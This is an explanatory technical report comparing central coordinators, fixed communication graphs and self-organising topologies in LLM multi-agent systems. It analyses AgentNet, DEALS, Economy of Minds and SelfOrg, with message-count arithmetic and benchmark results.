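# Self-organising interaction topologies in LLM multi-agent systems compared with central coordinators and fixed communication graphs

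## Coordinators, fixed graphs and agents that choose their partners

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange information while working on a shared task. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude) that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. It plans a step, carries it out by, for example, searching the web or running code, and uses the result to plan the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the difference between an agent and an ordinary prompt or scripted workflow.

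The main reason to use more than one agent is the limited size of the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. Answers can get worse well before the window is full. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists three situations in which several agents consistently beat one: when material from one part of the job could crowd out what another part needs, when the parts can run at the same time, and when they call for different tools and instructions. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent did for equivalent tasks. The company has also seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better prompting of one agent worked as well.

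### One report, three designs

A group of agents needs some rule for who works with whom. Suppose four agents must write a report on a new battery technology, and the report needs evidence from academic papers, industry reports, patent filings and news coverage.

A central coordinator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In a research task, it might search the news itself and assign papers, industry reports and patents to three other agents. Each worker returns a summary, and the coordinator writes the report. The workers never talk to each other, so if the agent reading papers finds that the leading researcher has founded a company, the agent reading industry reports learns of it only if the coordinator notices the connection and passes it on.

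With a fixed graph, a human designer decides before the work starts which agents can send information to which others. The map of these channels is the group's topology, or communication graph, with agents as nodes and channels as links. The designer might pick a chain, in which the agent reading papers hands its notes to the agent searching patents, and so on through industry and news, with the last agent writing the report. A chain is the simplest directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose links have a direction and never form a loop, so work passes through it in order. It takes little compute and is easy to follow. But if the patent agent finds an inventor whose papers matter, it has no link back to the agent that read the papers.

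In a self-organising group, the agents' own choices during the work determine the division of labour or the topology. All four agents start from the same request. One takes the patents and another takes the papers. The agent on the papers writes directly to whichever agent has the industry reports about the founder's company, and if the news coverage is thin, the agent on the news switches to helping with the patents. The agents can send each other direct messages or use a shared board, where they post tasks, claims and findings for all to read.

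Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses almost the same task to illustrate the shared workspace, and warns that two agents may pursue the same lead. Worse, agents may keep responding to each other's posts, using tokens without making progress. Anthropic therefore recommends an explicit stopping rule, such as a time budget or a set number of cycles without new findings.

### What developers build

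The best-known frameworks of 2023 fixed most of how agents would interact in advance. ChatDev and MetaGPT gave their agents roles in a software company and passed the work down a set pipeline, while AutoGen built its systems around a conversation among agents. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the dialogue loop as AutoGen's fixed rule.

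Anthropic's 2026 guide sorts current practice into five patterns:

- In generator-verifier, one agent produces a draft and another checks it against stated criteria, in a loop.
- Orchestrator-subagent is the central coordinator under another name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way.
- In agent teams, a coordinator starts long-lived workers, which claim tasks from a shared queue and build up familiarity with their part of the job.
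- A message bus is a channel on which agents publish events and subscribe to topics, while a router delivers the matching messages.
- Shared state is the common workspace without any coordinator.

Anthropic advises most developers to start with the orchestrator because it says this pattern handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead, meaning the extra tokens or turns that a group uses compared with a single agent. According to *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), most multi-agent systems built on language models still rely on central orchestration with a predefined workflow. Self-organising systems are less common but have been run at scale, and one of them, Agensh, has run a shared board with up to 1,024 agents.

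### Who assigns, who connects, and whether the links move

The literature often labels these designs "centralised" or "decentralised", which obscures differences among them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines a distributed design as one without a global coordinator, in which agents interact peer to peer and each decides locally where to send the work. This definition combines three things that can vary separately: who assigns the work, who decides which agents are linked, and whether those links change during the work.

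Other work has separated some of these. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, puts control, information flow, task delegation and communication structure on separate axes. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, consider when a system's structure is decided (before deployment, before a particular run, or during it) and how far it can still change. The graph in round t is G_t = (V, E_t), where V is the set of agents and E_t the set of links. A link from one agent to another means that the second can see the first one's output. In a fixed graph, E_t is the same in every round. If E_t varies, systems can still differ in who chooses it.

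A system can have a fixed communication graph without a central coordinator. In all-to-all debate, for example, every agent answers the whole question, then reads every other agent's answer and revises its own over a few rounds. Nobody assigns tasks, but the designer sets every link in advance and agents cannot add or drop any. This report uses "decentralised" to mean only that a system has no central coordinator.

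The opposite mixture exists too. In DySCo, a debate system that Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, designed, the graph changes in every round while the agents have no say in it. For each possible link from agent j to agent i, a scoring program computes

s_ij = αT_j + βc_j + γD_ij + δH_ij − ηL_j

Here T_j is the trust that agent j has earned so far, c_j its current confidence, D_ij the disagreement between the two agents' answers, H_ij how relevant j's role is to i, and L_j the token cost of reading j's message. The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. Each agent then receives messages from its k highest-scoring senders. An outside program, not the agents, does this rewiring (adding, dropping or re-weighting links while the system runs). A coordinator can also do it, as in Qi and colleagues' Puppeteer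 framework, where a central node rebuilds the pathways among the agents as the task demands. In many systems that *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists, an optimiser or a trained graph designer sets the topology.

In the contract net, a 1980 protocol that Moore discusses, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. The agents influence who does what, but every link runs to the manager.

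| Design | Who assigns the work | Who decides the links | Do the links change during the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | The coordinator | The designer | Workers may come and go; the shape stays a star |
| Role pipeline (ChatDev, MetaGPT) | The designer | The designer | No |
| All-to-all debate | Nobody; each agent answers the whole question | The designer | No |
| DySCo | Nobody; each agent answers the whole question | A scoring program | Yes, every round |
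| Contract net | A manager, on the agents' bids | The designer | No |
| Shared board without a coordinator | The agents | The agents, by what they choose to read | Yes |

A communication graph can also misrepresent what each agent knows. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) points out that a star with few links may still let every agent see everything if they all work in one shared environment. For example, four agents that report only to a coordinator but save their notes in the same folder are effectively using a shared board.

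### Counting messages

In a star of n agents, including the coordinator, one round takes 2(n − 1) messages, because the coordinator sends an instruction to each of the other agents and each reports back. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) gives the general form, in which a leader that queries k peers causes 2k messages, and k = n − 1 is the full star. In all-to-all debate among n agents, each sends its answer to the n − 1 others, so a round takes n(n − 1) messages. If each agent instead contacts k partners, the round takes kn messages, or 2kn if the partners reply.

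| Agents (n) | Star, 2(n − 1) | All-to-all, n(n − 1) | Three partners each, 3n | Tokens the star's coordinator reads, at 500 per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 62 | 992 | 96 | 15,500 |
| 256 | 510 | 65,280 | 768 | 127,500 |

With four agents, contacting three partners each is the same as all-to-all, so the two can't be compared at that size. At 256 agents, all-to-all needs 85 times as many messages as three partners each and 128 times as many as the star. The star needs the fewest messages at every size in the table, so message totals give no reason to drop the coordinator.

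Critics of central coordinators object that one agent has to read every worker's messages. If each worker reports 500 tokens, the coordinator of 256 agents reads 127,500 tokens per round. In all-to-all debate every agent reads that many, for a total of about 32.6 million tokens per round. If each agent has three partners, it reads 1,500 tokens per round on average, whatever the size of the group.

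Gou and Liu cap the number of messages that each agent receives, which limits every agent's load. A rule that caps only how many partners an agent contacts limits the average load but not the load on any one agent. If 255 agents all pick the same partner, that partner becomes a hub, an agent with far more links than most others, and reads everything the coordinator would have read.

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) express the reading load as a hard limit. If the context window holds W tokens and each report takes m, a coordinator can read at most W/m reports. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 400 reports of 500 tokens, enough for one report from each of 256 agents. The reports would no longer fit if the coordinator kept those from two rounds, or if each report grew to 2,000 tokens.

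Like self-organisation, a tree of coordinators gets around the limit. Sixteen middle managers each read 8,000 tokens of reports from sixteen workers, and the top coordinator reads sixteen summaries. But each relay loses some information, so in Liu and colleagues' model the star, which avoids the extra relay, is the better design as long as the reports fit in the window.

Removing links can also make consensus less reliable. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* covers coordination problems in which 4 to 100 agents could talk only to their direct neighbours. Agents reached consensus consistently only when the graph was fully connected.

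### Four claims for self-organisation

Advocates of self-organisation make four main claims for it, and each needs a test of its own.

The claim that follows most directly from the arithmetic is that self-organising groups have no bottleneck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the supervisor as a token bottleneck and recommends the centralised design for teams of three to five agents. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reports that the orchestrator was responsible for most task failures, and the agents that carried out its instructions for only 32.4%. Removing the orchestrator may not prevent planning failures, because the group's members still have to do the planning. The claim about bottlenecks holds up only if results stay good as the group grows.

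The second claim is that self-organising topologies adapt to the task. A designer has to guess the right graph beforehand, whereas agents can change partners if the problem turns out differently. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents trained to decide among themselves who should act adapted faster than a single-agent baseline to new goals in a crafting task, and adding agents improved the group's results without more training. However, a comparison with a single agent cannot establish that the changing links caused these gains. That would require running the same agents on a fixed graph as well.

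Self-organisation is also supposed to remove the single point of failure. Anthropic notes that if one agent on a shared store stops, the others carry on, whereas the failure of a coordinator or router halts everything. *PANDA* (2026), which presents a decentralised architecture for large groups of agents, reports that tasks survived failures of the orchestration and the underlying machines. An obvious way to test this is to switch agents off mid-task and check the result. However, an agent that keeps running and posts wrong findings to a board that everyone reads does more harm than one that crashes. Qi and colleagues warn that distributed designs make it substantially harder to resolve conflicts and maintain overall coherence.

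Self-organising agents are supposed to specialise without anyone assigning them roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains how this might work through bidding. Each agent estimates how well it could do a task, agents that are good at code bid high on code, and a busy agent loses to an idle one. Language models often overrate their own abilities, so the guide recommends considering an agent's past success on similar tasks as well as its stated confidence. An experiment would have to show that agents do better in roles that emerge this way than in roles assigned by a designer or coordinator.

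### What a fair test needs

A fair test of any of these claims needs a compute-matched single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent working alone on the same task, with every system given the same number of tokens or steps. If four agents use 100,000 tokens between them and are compared with one quick attempt by a single agent that uses 25,000, the result mostly reflects the difference in tokens.

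In theory, the gap should shrink once budgets are equal, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' model, averaging the estimates of N agents with perfect communication leaves an error of v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where v is the mean squared error of one agent and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. With independent errors (ρ = 0), four agents cut the error to 25% of v and 256 agents cut it to 0.4%. With ρ = 0.4, four agents leave 55% and 256 agents leave 40%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 40%. Liu and colleagues checked the theory on simulations, so the exact figures should not be applied to real agents, but the lower limit is worth remembering when a system is promoted for its size.

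Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate and a sequential pipeline, on questions that require linking several facts in sequence. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens. Averaged over four models and two question sets, the single agent got 41.8% right at 1,000 tokens, against 38.8% for debate, the best of the five designs. At 10,000 tokens the gap had nearly closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and a team with assigned roles at 42.3%. The single agent clearly lost only at 100 tokens, a budget too small for any system to reason usefully.

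Tran and Kiela's explanation is that messages between agents summarise a context, and a summary cannot add information about the right answer. The argument assumes that one agent can see the whole context and use it well. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential pipeline beat the single agent. Their tests used models from 2025 and no tools. The battery report would be harder for a single agent, which would have to search four bodies of evidence and keep its findings in one context window.

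Even if a self-organising system beats a single agent with the same compute, self-organisation may not be the cause. Testing that requires running the same agents on the same budget under a coordinator and on a fixed graph. Yubin Kim and colleagues did roughly this when they compared five architectures on equal budgets.

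## AgentNet: agents that pass tasks to one another

AgentNet gives each task to one agent, which can do the work itself or pass it to another agent. No agent assigns work to the rest or collects their results. Yang, Chai and colleagues, who presented the system in *AgentNet* (NeurIPS 2025), object to central coordinators as bottlenecks and single points of failure. They also raise a privacy concern, since companies or research labs whose agents cooperate may not want to send their data through a central controller.

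### What each agent stores

Every agent consists of a router, which decides what should happen to a task, and an executor, which does the work. A language model runs both. Agents differ in what they have stored:

- a capability vector, which is a list of scores for different kinds of work, such as reasoning or language
- a router memory, which holds the agent's past decisions to execute, split or forward a task
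- an executor memory, which holds its past work

An entry in either memory records the query, the state of the task when the agent received it, and what the agent did. Agents store only their own steps. Each memory has a fixed size, and when it is full, the agent prompts its language model to pick the least useful entry to drop, based on how often the agent has used each entry, how recent it is and how much it differs from the others.

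When a task arrives, the agent compares it with its stored entries using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. It puts the k closest entries in its prompt as worked examples. The router's examples show how the agent handled similar requests, perhaps by passing them on, and the executor's show how it solved them. Both parts use the examples first to reason about the task and then to choose an action. AgentNet learns only by updating its memories, capability scores and link weights, and the language model itself never changes.

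### Execute, split or forward

To choose the first agent, AgentNet estimates which capabilities the task needs, using preset rules for simple tasks and a language model for compound ones. The result is a vector c_task, and the task goes to the agent whose own vector is most similar:

first agent = the i that maximises sim(c_task, c_i)

That agent's router can execute the whole task, forward it unchanged, or split it, which means doing the part that suits the agent and sending on the rest. After a split, the next agent receives the results so far but not the reasoning behind the split, so one agent's bad plan does not spread. The receiver is the best match for the remaining work among all agents except the sender:

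next agent = the k ≠ i that maximises sim(c_rest, c_k)

Once the task is over, AgentNet updates the capabilities of the agents that took part and the weights of the links that the task used:

c_i ← βc_i + (1 − β)Δc_i

w_ij ← αw_ij + (1 − α)S_ij

Here Δc_i is the ability that agent i has just shown, and S_ij measures how well the task went after i passed it to j. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more slowly past results lose influence. AgentNet then prunes every link whose weight is at or below a threshold θ.

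The network starts fully connected, with every weight at 1.00. If S runs from 0 to 1, no weight can rise above 1, so "strengthening" a link only restores weight it lost through earlier failures. A link that no task uses keeps its weight, so links are pruned only because of failures.

The published formulas choose the next agent using capability scores, not the weights. They consider all the other agents, including any whose link from the sender has been cut. As published, the weights therefore only record which agents have worked well together. The running system may also give its routers information about which links remain, but the equations don't include this.

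Yang and colleagues require each task's route to be a directed acyclic graph because forwarding leaves the task unchanged. If agent 1 forwards a task to agent 2 and agent 2 forwards it back, agent 1 faces the same query with the same memories, since these change only after the task ends. Yang and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time for the same input. Agent 1 would therefore probably forward the task again, and the two agents could repeat this forever. AgentNet prevents this by keeping a list of the agents a task has visited and never sending the task back to one of them. With n agents, a task can change hands at most n − 1 times. Only each task's route is acyclic, as the network starts with links in both directions between every pair of agents.

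In the published pseudocode, an agent looking for a receiver excludes only itself, so agent 2's best match may well be agent 1, and the task would then stop without an answer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which three agents in a row forward a question, so the running system presumably skips agents that have already seen the task.

### One task through four agents

The numbers in this example are invented. The task is to read a German invoice, calculate the total with tax, and write a short program that does the same for any such invoice. Let α = 0.8 and θ = 0.5.

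1. Agent 1 is the best overall match and receives the task. Its router retrieves cases in which it passed on foreign-language documents, and it forwards the task.
2. Agent 2 is the next best match. It splits the task, translates the invoice with its past translations as examples, and sends on the translation.
3. Agent 3 is the best match for what remains, the calculation and the program. It also splits the task, and it works out the total.
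4. Agent 4 is the best match for programming. It executes the rest and returns the answer.

If the program works, the link from agent 2 to agent 3 goes from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The table shows all three links.

| Link | Weight before | After a success (S = 1) | After a failure (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.48, pruned |
| 3 → 4 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.42, pruned |

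The formula doesn't specify whether S refers to the whole task or to one agent's part of it. The failure column assumes that AgentNet scores every link by the final result, so a bug in agent 4's program also cuts the link from agent 2 to agent 3, even though agent 3 got the total right.

Agent 3's score for arithmetic also changes. With β = 0.8 and Δc = 1, a score of 0.60 rises to 0.68. Agent 3 is now more likely to receive the next calculation, which would add another worked example to its memory. Agents can specialise like this without anyone giving them roles, but one that gets lucky early may keep receiving work that another could do better.

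### Scores with three agents

Yang and colleagues ran AgentNet on several hundred training problems per benchmark, then tested it on new ones: 140 mathematics problems from MATH, 100 introductory programming problems from APPS, and 100 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). AgentNet had three agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved.

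| System | Design | MATH | APPS | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent that alternates reasoning and action | 55.7 | 17 | 80 |
| Self-consistency | One model, majority vote over several attempts | 54.3 | 43 | 85 |
| Synapse | One agent with complete worked examples in its prompt | 77.1 | 60 | 79 |
| MetaGPT | Fixed roles in a pipeline | 73.6 | 56 | 53 |
| AFlow | Workflow chosen by an automated search | 85.0 | 37 | 75 |
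| MorphAgent | Agents that revise their own role profiles | 80.7 | 0 | 56 |
| AgentNet | Agents that pass tasks to one another | 85.0 | 58 | 86 |

AgentNet was the only system to do well on all three benchmarks, averaging 76% against 72% for Synapse, the next best. But on each benchmark at least one other system roughly matched it. AFlow tied with it on MATH, self-consistency got one fewer question right on BBH, and Synapse solved two more problems on APPS, the programming benchmark. Differences this small mean little with 100 questions, and Yang and colleagues report 54% for AgentNet on APPS in another table. MorphAgent scored zero on APPS because its code did not compile, so that result is not evidence about how agents should be connected.

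Synapse also uses worked examples and performs strongly with only one agent, which suggests that much of AgentNet's advantage comes from its memories. The results without the practice phase are consistent with this. AgentNet fell from 85.0% to 77.9% on MATH and from 86% to 76% on BBH, which is below a single ReAct agent. On API-Bank, a test of calling software functions correctly, it fell from 32% to 23%. However, practice fills the memories, adjusts the capability scores and reshapes the links all at once. The experiment did not include a team that kept its memories but had fixed links, so it does not show how much rewiring contributes.

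Another removal test replaced parts of the router with random choices. BBH scores fell more when the router chose at random whether to execute, split or forward a task than when it chose the next agent at random. This would be expected if the agents are copies of one model that differ only in their memories, because the choice of agent then matters less than the choice of action.

The same test included a central "global router", the closest thing in the study to a coordinator that assigns tasks as they arrive. Yang and colleagues plot its score, but the advantage they describe in the text is over the random versions. Their claim to outperform centralised systems therefore rests mainly on a comparison with MetaGPT, a fixed pipeline from 2023.

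Yang and colleagues report no token counts and did not match budgets, so the results cannot show whether AgentNet beats a single agent given the same compute. In a peer review titled *Review of AgentNet*, Skianis (2025) noted that every agent runs a language model for routing as well as for the work, and found it unclear whether Yang and colleagues had repeated their runs. Xu (2025), in a peer review of the same title, asked them to measure communication overhead and total delay against a single agent. The overhead can be large. In one published example, a multiple-choice question about the order of adjectives went through five agents, of which three only forwarded it, the fourth found the answer, and the fifth confirmed it. A single ReAct agent got that question wrong in one step, but it could have made several attempts with the same number of model calls.

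The largest runs had nine agents. Going from three agents with 30 memory entries each to nine with 40 each raised training accuracy on BBH from 80.4% to 81.2%, and test accuracy ranged from 80% to 86% across the sizes tried. The agents' capability scores diverged more in larger groups, so the agents did specialise, but this barely affected accuracy.

AgentNet also did worse when other researchers ran it on weaker models. *DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new routing system, again with three agents. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 37.1% over three benchmarks, against 48.6% for a single ReAct agent. It beat the single agent by 3.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.5 on Mistral-7B, but on the exam-style questions of MMLU-Pro it scored below the single agent with all three models. A likely reason is that small models can misjudge when to split or forward a task, and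 so fail tasks they could have solved alone.

### What all the agents share

Yang and colleagues call AgentNet "fully decentralized". In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a 25,000-task comparison of coordination protocols, Dochkina (2026) writes that AgentNet "remains centralized" and lists its coordination as a fixed DAG.

Calling AgentNet "fixed" is hard to defend, because its routers choose a new route for each task and the choice changes as capability scores change. Dochkina also describes AgentNet as retrieving whole graphs, but its agents retrieve individual past steps.

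AgentNet has several centralized parts. Before any agent sees a task, a shared program estimates what the task needs, ranks every agent and picks the one to receive it first. That program needs an up-to-date copy of all the capability vectors, as does any router that has to find the best receiver. The published algorithm is a single loop that handles one task at a time, keeps the list of visited agents and updates one matrix of link weights. Something also has to judge whether each task succeeded.

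AgentNet has no central coordinator in the usual sense, since no agent plans the whole task or reads every agent's results. The agent that holds a task decides whether to execute, split or forward it, drawing on a private memory. But AgentNet depends on a shared index and a shared dispatcher, and if either fails, no new task can start. The robustness test varied the number of agents and the size of their memories but did not make any agent fail, so it does not support the claim of fault tolerance. Skianis notes that no experiment measured how much data the agents exposed to each other.

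Giving every agent its own copy of the index would remove much of this dependence. A task that passed through four agents in a group of 256 would then require 4 × 255 = 1,020 short messages to report the new scores. Finding the right receiver may be the harder problem. Yang and colleagues write that their routers choose from a small pool of known candidates and that the choice becomes much harder with hundreds or thousands of agents.

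### Forwarding by workload and success rate

DEALS (Decentralized Expertise-Aware Load Serving) does not let the language model choose which agent receives a task. Huang and colleagues designed it for a stream of tasks that arrive together, where sending every task to the best agent would create a long queue there and leave other agents idle. It adapts a method for routing packets in data networks, in which congested nodes send traffic to less congested neighbours.

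Each agent keeps a queue for every type of task, such as mathematics or law, and an estimate of its own success rate on that type:

q_i = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The added constants keep an agent with one lucky success from appearing perfect. It gets 2/3 instead of 1. For each neighbour j, agent i then computes a score:

R_ij = B_i − B_j + V(q_j − q_i)

B is the number of tasks of this type that an agent has waiting or in progress, and V sets how much skill counts relative to workload. Agent i forwards the task to the highest-scoring neighbour if that score is above 1, and otherwise keeps it. The agent that keeps the task uses its language model to finish it, or to solve part of it and put the rest back in the queue.

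Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent i has 6 mathematics tasks and succeeds 50% of the time, while agent j has 8 and succeeds 80% of the time. With V = 0, the score is −2 and i keeps the task. With V = 20, the score is −2 + 20 × 0.3 = 4, and i forwards the task to j.

DEALS allows cyclic routes. An agent cannot return a task directly to the agent that just sent it, but the task can come back through a third agent. A limit of three hops stops it from circulating indefinitely. The routers need no global index because each uses only its own numbers and those its direct neighbours report. In the experiments, however, the graph was fixed and linked every agent to every other, with three, five or seven agents. DEALS therefore decentralises the division of labour without letting agents change their links.

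Huang and colleagues compared DEALS with AgentNet and with GPTSwarm and AgentPrune, which optimise the communication graph. DEALS had the highest average accuracy in all four three-agent teams, three of which each ran copies of one small model, while the fourth had one agent each from Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Its largest lead was in the mixed team, where it scored 66.5% against AgentNet's 57.8%. DEALS also completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute, but AgentNet handles one task at a time while each DEALS agent can work on nine, so the speed-up is mainly evidence for parallel work, whatever the routing rule.

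The accuracy lead depends heavily on V. For the mixed team, Huang and colleagues' scores across the three benchmarks average 47.8% at V = 0, 57.9% at V = 20 and 58.6% at V = 40, about the same as AgentNet. The team reaches the 66.5% they report as their main result only at V = 80, the highest of the six values tried.

At V = 80, the routers had learned to send nearly everything to the model that was better at mathematics. The Qwen agent produced 138 of the 140 final answers on MATH, Llama produced two and Mistral none. The mixed team's average was almost the same as that of three Qwen agents, which scored 66.1%. In teams made up of copies of one model, changing V made little difference, which fits AgentNet's result that a random choice of receiver did limited harm. The routing kept weak agents from doing much damage but did not make them useful. A pool of five agents with some weaker models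 reached 72.9% on MATH, and adding two more Llama agents lowered the score to 67.9%.

### Bidding for the right to act

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents compete in auctions and no one passes them tasks. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices coordinate people whose knowledge no central planner could collect. The computer scientist Eric Baum built an early version with simple programs in the 1990s, and *Economy of Minds* replaces those programs with language-model agents.

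Each agent has two prompts, a fixed bid and a balance of wealth. One prompt describes when the agent should wake up, and the other describes what it should do. At every step, all agents look at the current state of the task, and those whose wake-up condition holds enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward the task pays at that step, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays its bid to the house.

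In an invented example of how payments assign credit, a planner bids 3, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6. They act in that order, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if correct | Gain if correct | Gain if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 to the house | 5 from the executor | +2 | +2 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 6 from the verifier | +1 | +1 |
| Verifier | 6 to the executor | 10 as the reward | +4 | −6 |

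At first, a wrong answer costs only the verifier, and a bad planner still makes a profit. But a verifier that keeps losing money goes bankrupt and disappears, and then nobody pays the executor, so the losses eventually reach the agents that caused them. Compared with AgentNet's success score, this gives each agent its own share of the credit without anyone judging the individual steps, but it takes many tasks.

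Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and those with negative wealth are removed. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and a language model rewrites the prompts of bankrupt agents to correct their mistakes. A new agent's first bid is slightly higher than its competitors' bids, which guarantees it one chance to act.

Qi, Su and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, chip design and the cost of moving data between cloud servers. They restricted the agents, for example to one tool each or to short answers. Their headline result is on MATH, where a population running Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% for one unrestricted agent, which is a published figure that they did not measure under their own conditions. The finance and chip design results are stronger evidence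 for the system. On the finance questions it averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. In chip design it reached an energy-delay product (a combined measure of energy use and running time, where lower is better) of 39.3, against 43.1.

On the finance questions, most of the gain in Economy of Minds came from improving the prompts over time, much as practice mattered more than the choice of receiver in AgentNet. Without auctions, the average fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%, but it fell to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26.0% without the rewriting of failed ones. When Qi, Su and colleagues added an agent with all the tools, it did not take over the market. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some of the specialists grew to between five and eight copies. In DEALS the strongest agent took nearly all the work, but it ran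 a better model than the others, whereas all agents in Economy of Minds run the same one.

The auctions have no coordinating agent, but they still need a shared program to collect the bids, pick the winner and keep the accounts. Choosing who acts also takes many language-model calls, because every agent uses one to check its wake-up condition. A population of 20 therefore makes 20 calls at each step before any agent starts work. To make the same choice, AgentNet runs one agent's router at a time, and DEALS needs only arithmetic.

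During testing, Qi, Su and colleagues freeze the population and switch off all payments. The bids never change either, so the auction amounts to a fixed ranking in which the highest-ranked agent whose condition holds acts. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) instead describes agents that learn how much to bid. When trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, these agents bid too little as the market matured, because the algorithm treated the smaller profits that come with stronger competition as a sign of bad bids.

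Researchers have evaluated AgentNet, DEALS and Economy of Minds only at small scale (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentCue*), so it is unknown how any of them would behave in a large group.

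## SelfOrg, DyTopo and ACTS: links redrawn in every round

AgentNet and DEALS pass a task from one agent to the next. In SelfOrg, DyTopo and ACTS, all the agents work on the same question at once, over several rounds. Each round has a new communication graph, which determines whose messages each agent reads. SelfOrg draws the graph by comparing the agents' answers. DyTopo compares short statements of what each agent needs and offers, and ACTS uses a small neural network trained on the results of earlier tasks.

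### SelfOrg: following the most typical answers

A language model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, reject the assumption that the same agents will behave the same way each time. Searching for the best graph for mathematics, or even for one question, depends on that assumption. SelfOrg instead draws its graph only after the agents have answered.

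In the opening round, each agent answers alone. A small embedding model turns the answer of agent n into a vector r_n, and SelfOrg uses the vectors to estimate how much each agent contributes. The estimate starts from the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player adds, on average, to the possible coalitions of the other players. An exact calculation for N agents means evaluating 2^N coalitions, so SelfOrg makes a single comparison per agent instead:

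ψ_n = cos(r_n, r_avg)

Here r_avg is the average of all the answer vectors, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An answer therefore has a high contribution when it resembles the group's average answer, whether or not it is correct.

Each agent then gets incoming links from the agents whose answers are most similar to its own, by default up to two, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. If the links form a loop, SelfOrg breaks it by deleting a link from a lower contributor to a higher one, which leaves a DAG.

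Suppose agents A and B answer 12 to a word problem, C answers 15 and D answers 40. The similarities in this example are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Contribution ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.87 |

A is slightly ahead of B before rounding. At first A, B and C all have links to one another, and D has links from A and B. Breaking the loops leaves A → B, A → C, B → C, A → D and B → D. In the next round A goes first and rereads the most central answer so far, B reads A's new answer, and C and D read the new answers from A and B. After the last round, SelfOrg averages the vectors again, weighted by contribution, and returns the existing answer closest to that average. With four agents and three rounds, one question takes up to 12 model calls.

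### When agreement is a sign of being right

SelfOrg cannot check whether an answer is right, so the theoretical argument for it depends on agents agreeing more often on the right answer than on a wrong one. Suppose an agent is right with probability p and gives wrong answer k with probability p_k. Two independent agents agree on the right answer with probability p², and on the same wrong answer with probability Σp_k². Tastan and colleagues prove that p² is larger if the wrong answers are spread out enough. It is sufficient that each wrong answer has a probability below p²/(1 − p).

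If an agent is right 30% of the time and its errors spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, at 5% each, two such agents agree on the right answer 9% of the time and on a wrong one 3.5% of the time. But if one tempting mistake accounts for 40% of each agent's answers and six others for 5% each, they agree on a wrong answer 17.5% of the time, about twice as often as on the right one.

To check the condition, Tastan and colleagues sampled 21 questions from three benchmarks and ran each one 100 times. The condition held for 20 of them. The exception was a five-option question on which the right answer came up 23% of the time and the most common wrong answer 21%, both close to chance. The sample probably leans towards easy questions, though. On the seven from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, the right answer came up 60% of the time on average, whereas the small model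 in the main experiments scores 36% on the whole benchmark.

Agreement also has to raise the contribution scores. Tastan and colleagues assume that any two correct answers have a cosine similarity of at least α, and that any pair containing a wrong answer has a cosine similarity of at most β, where β < α. They conclude that if at least two agents are right, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

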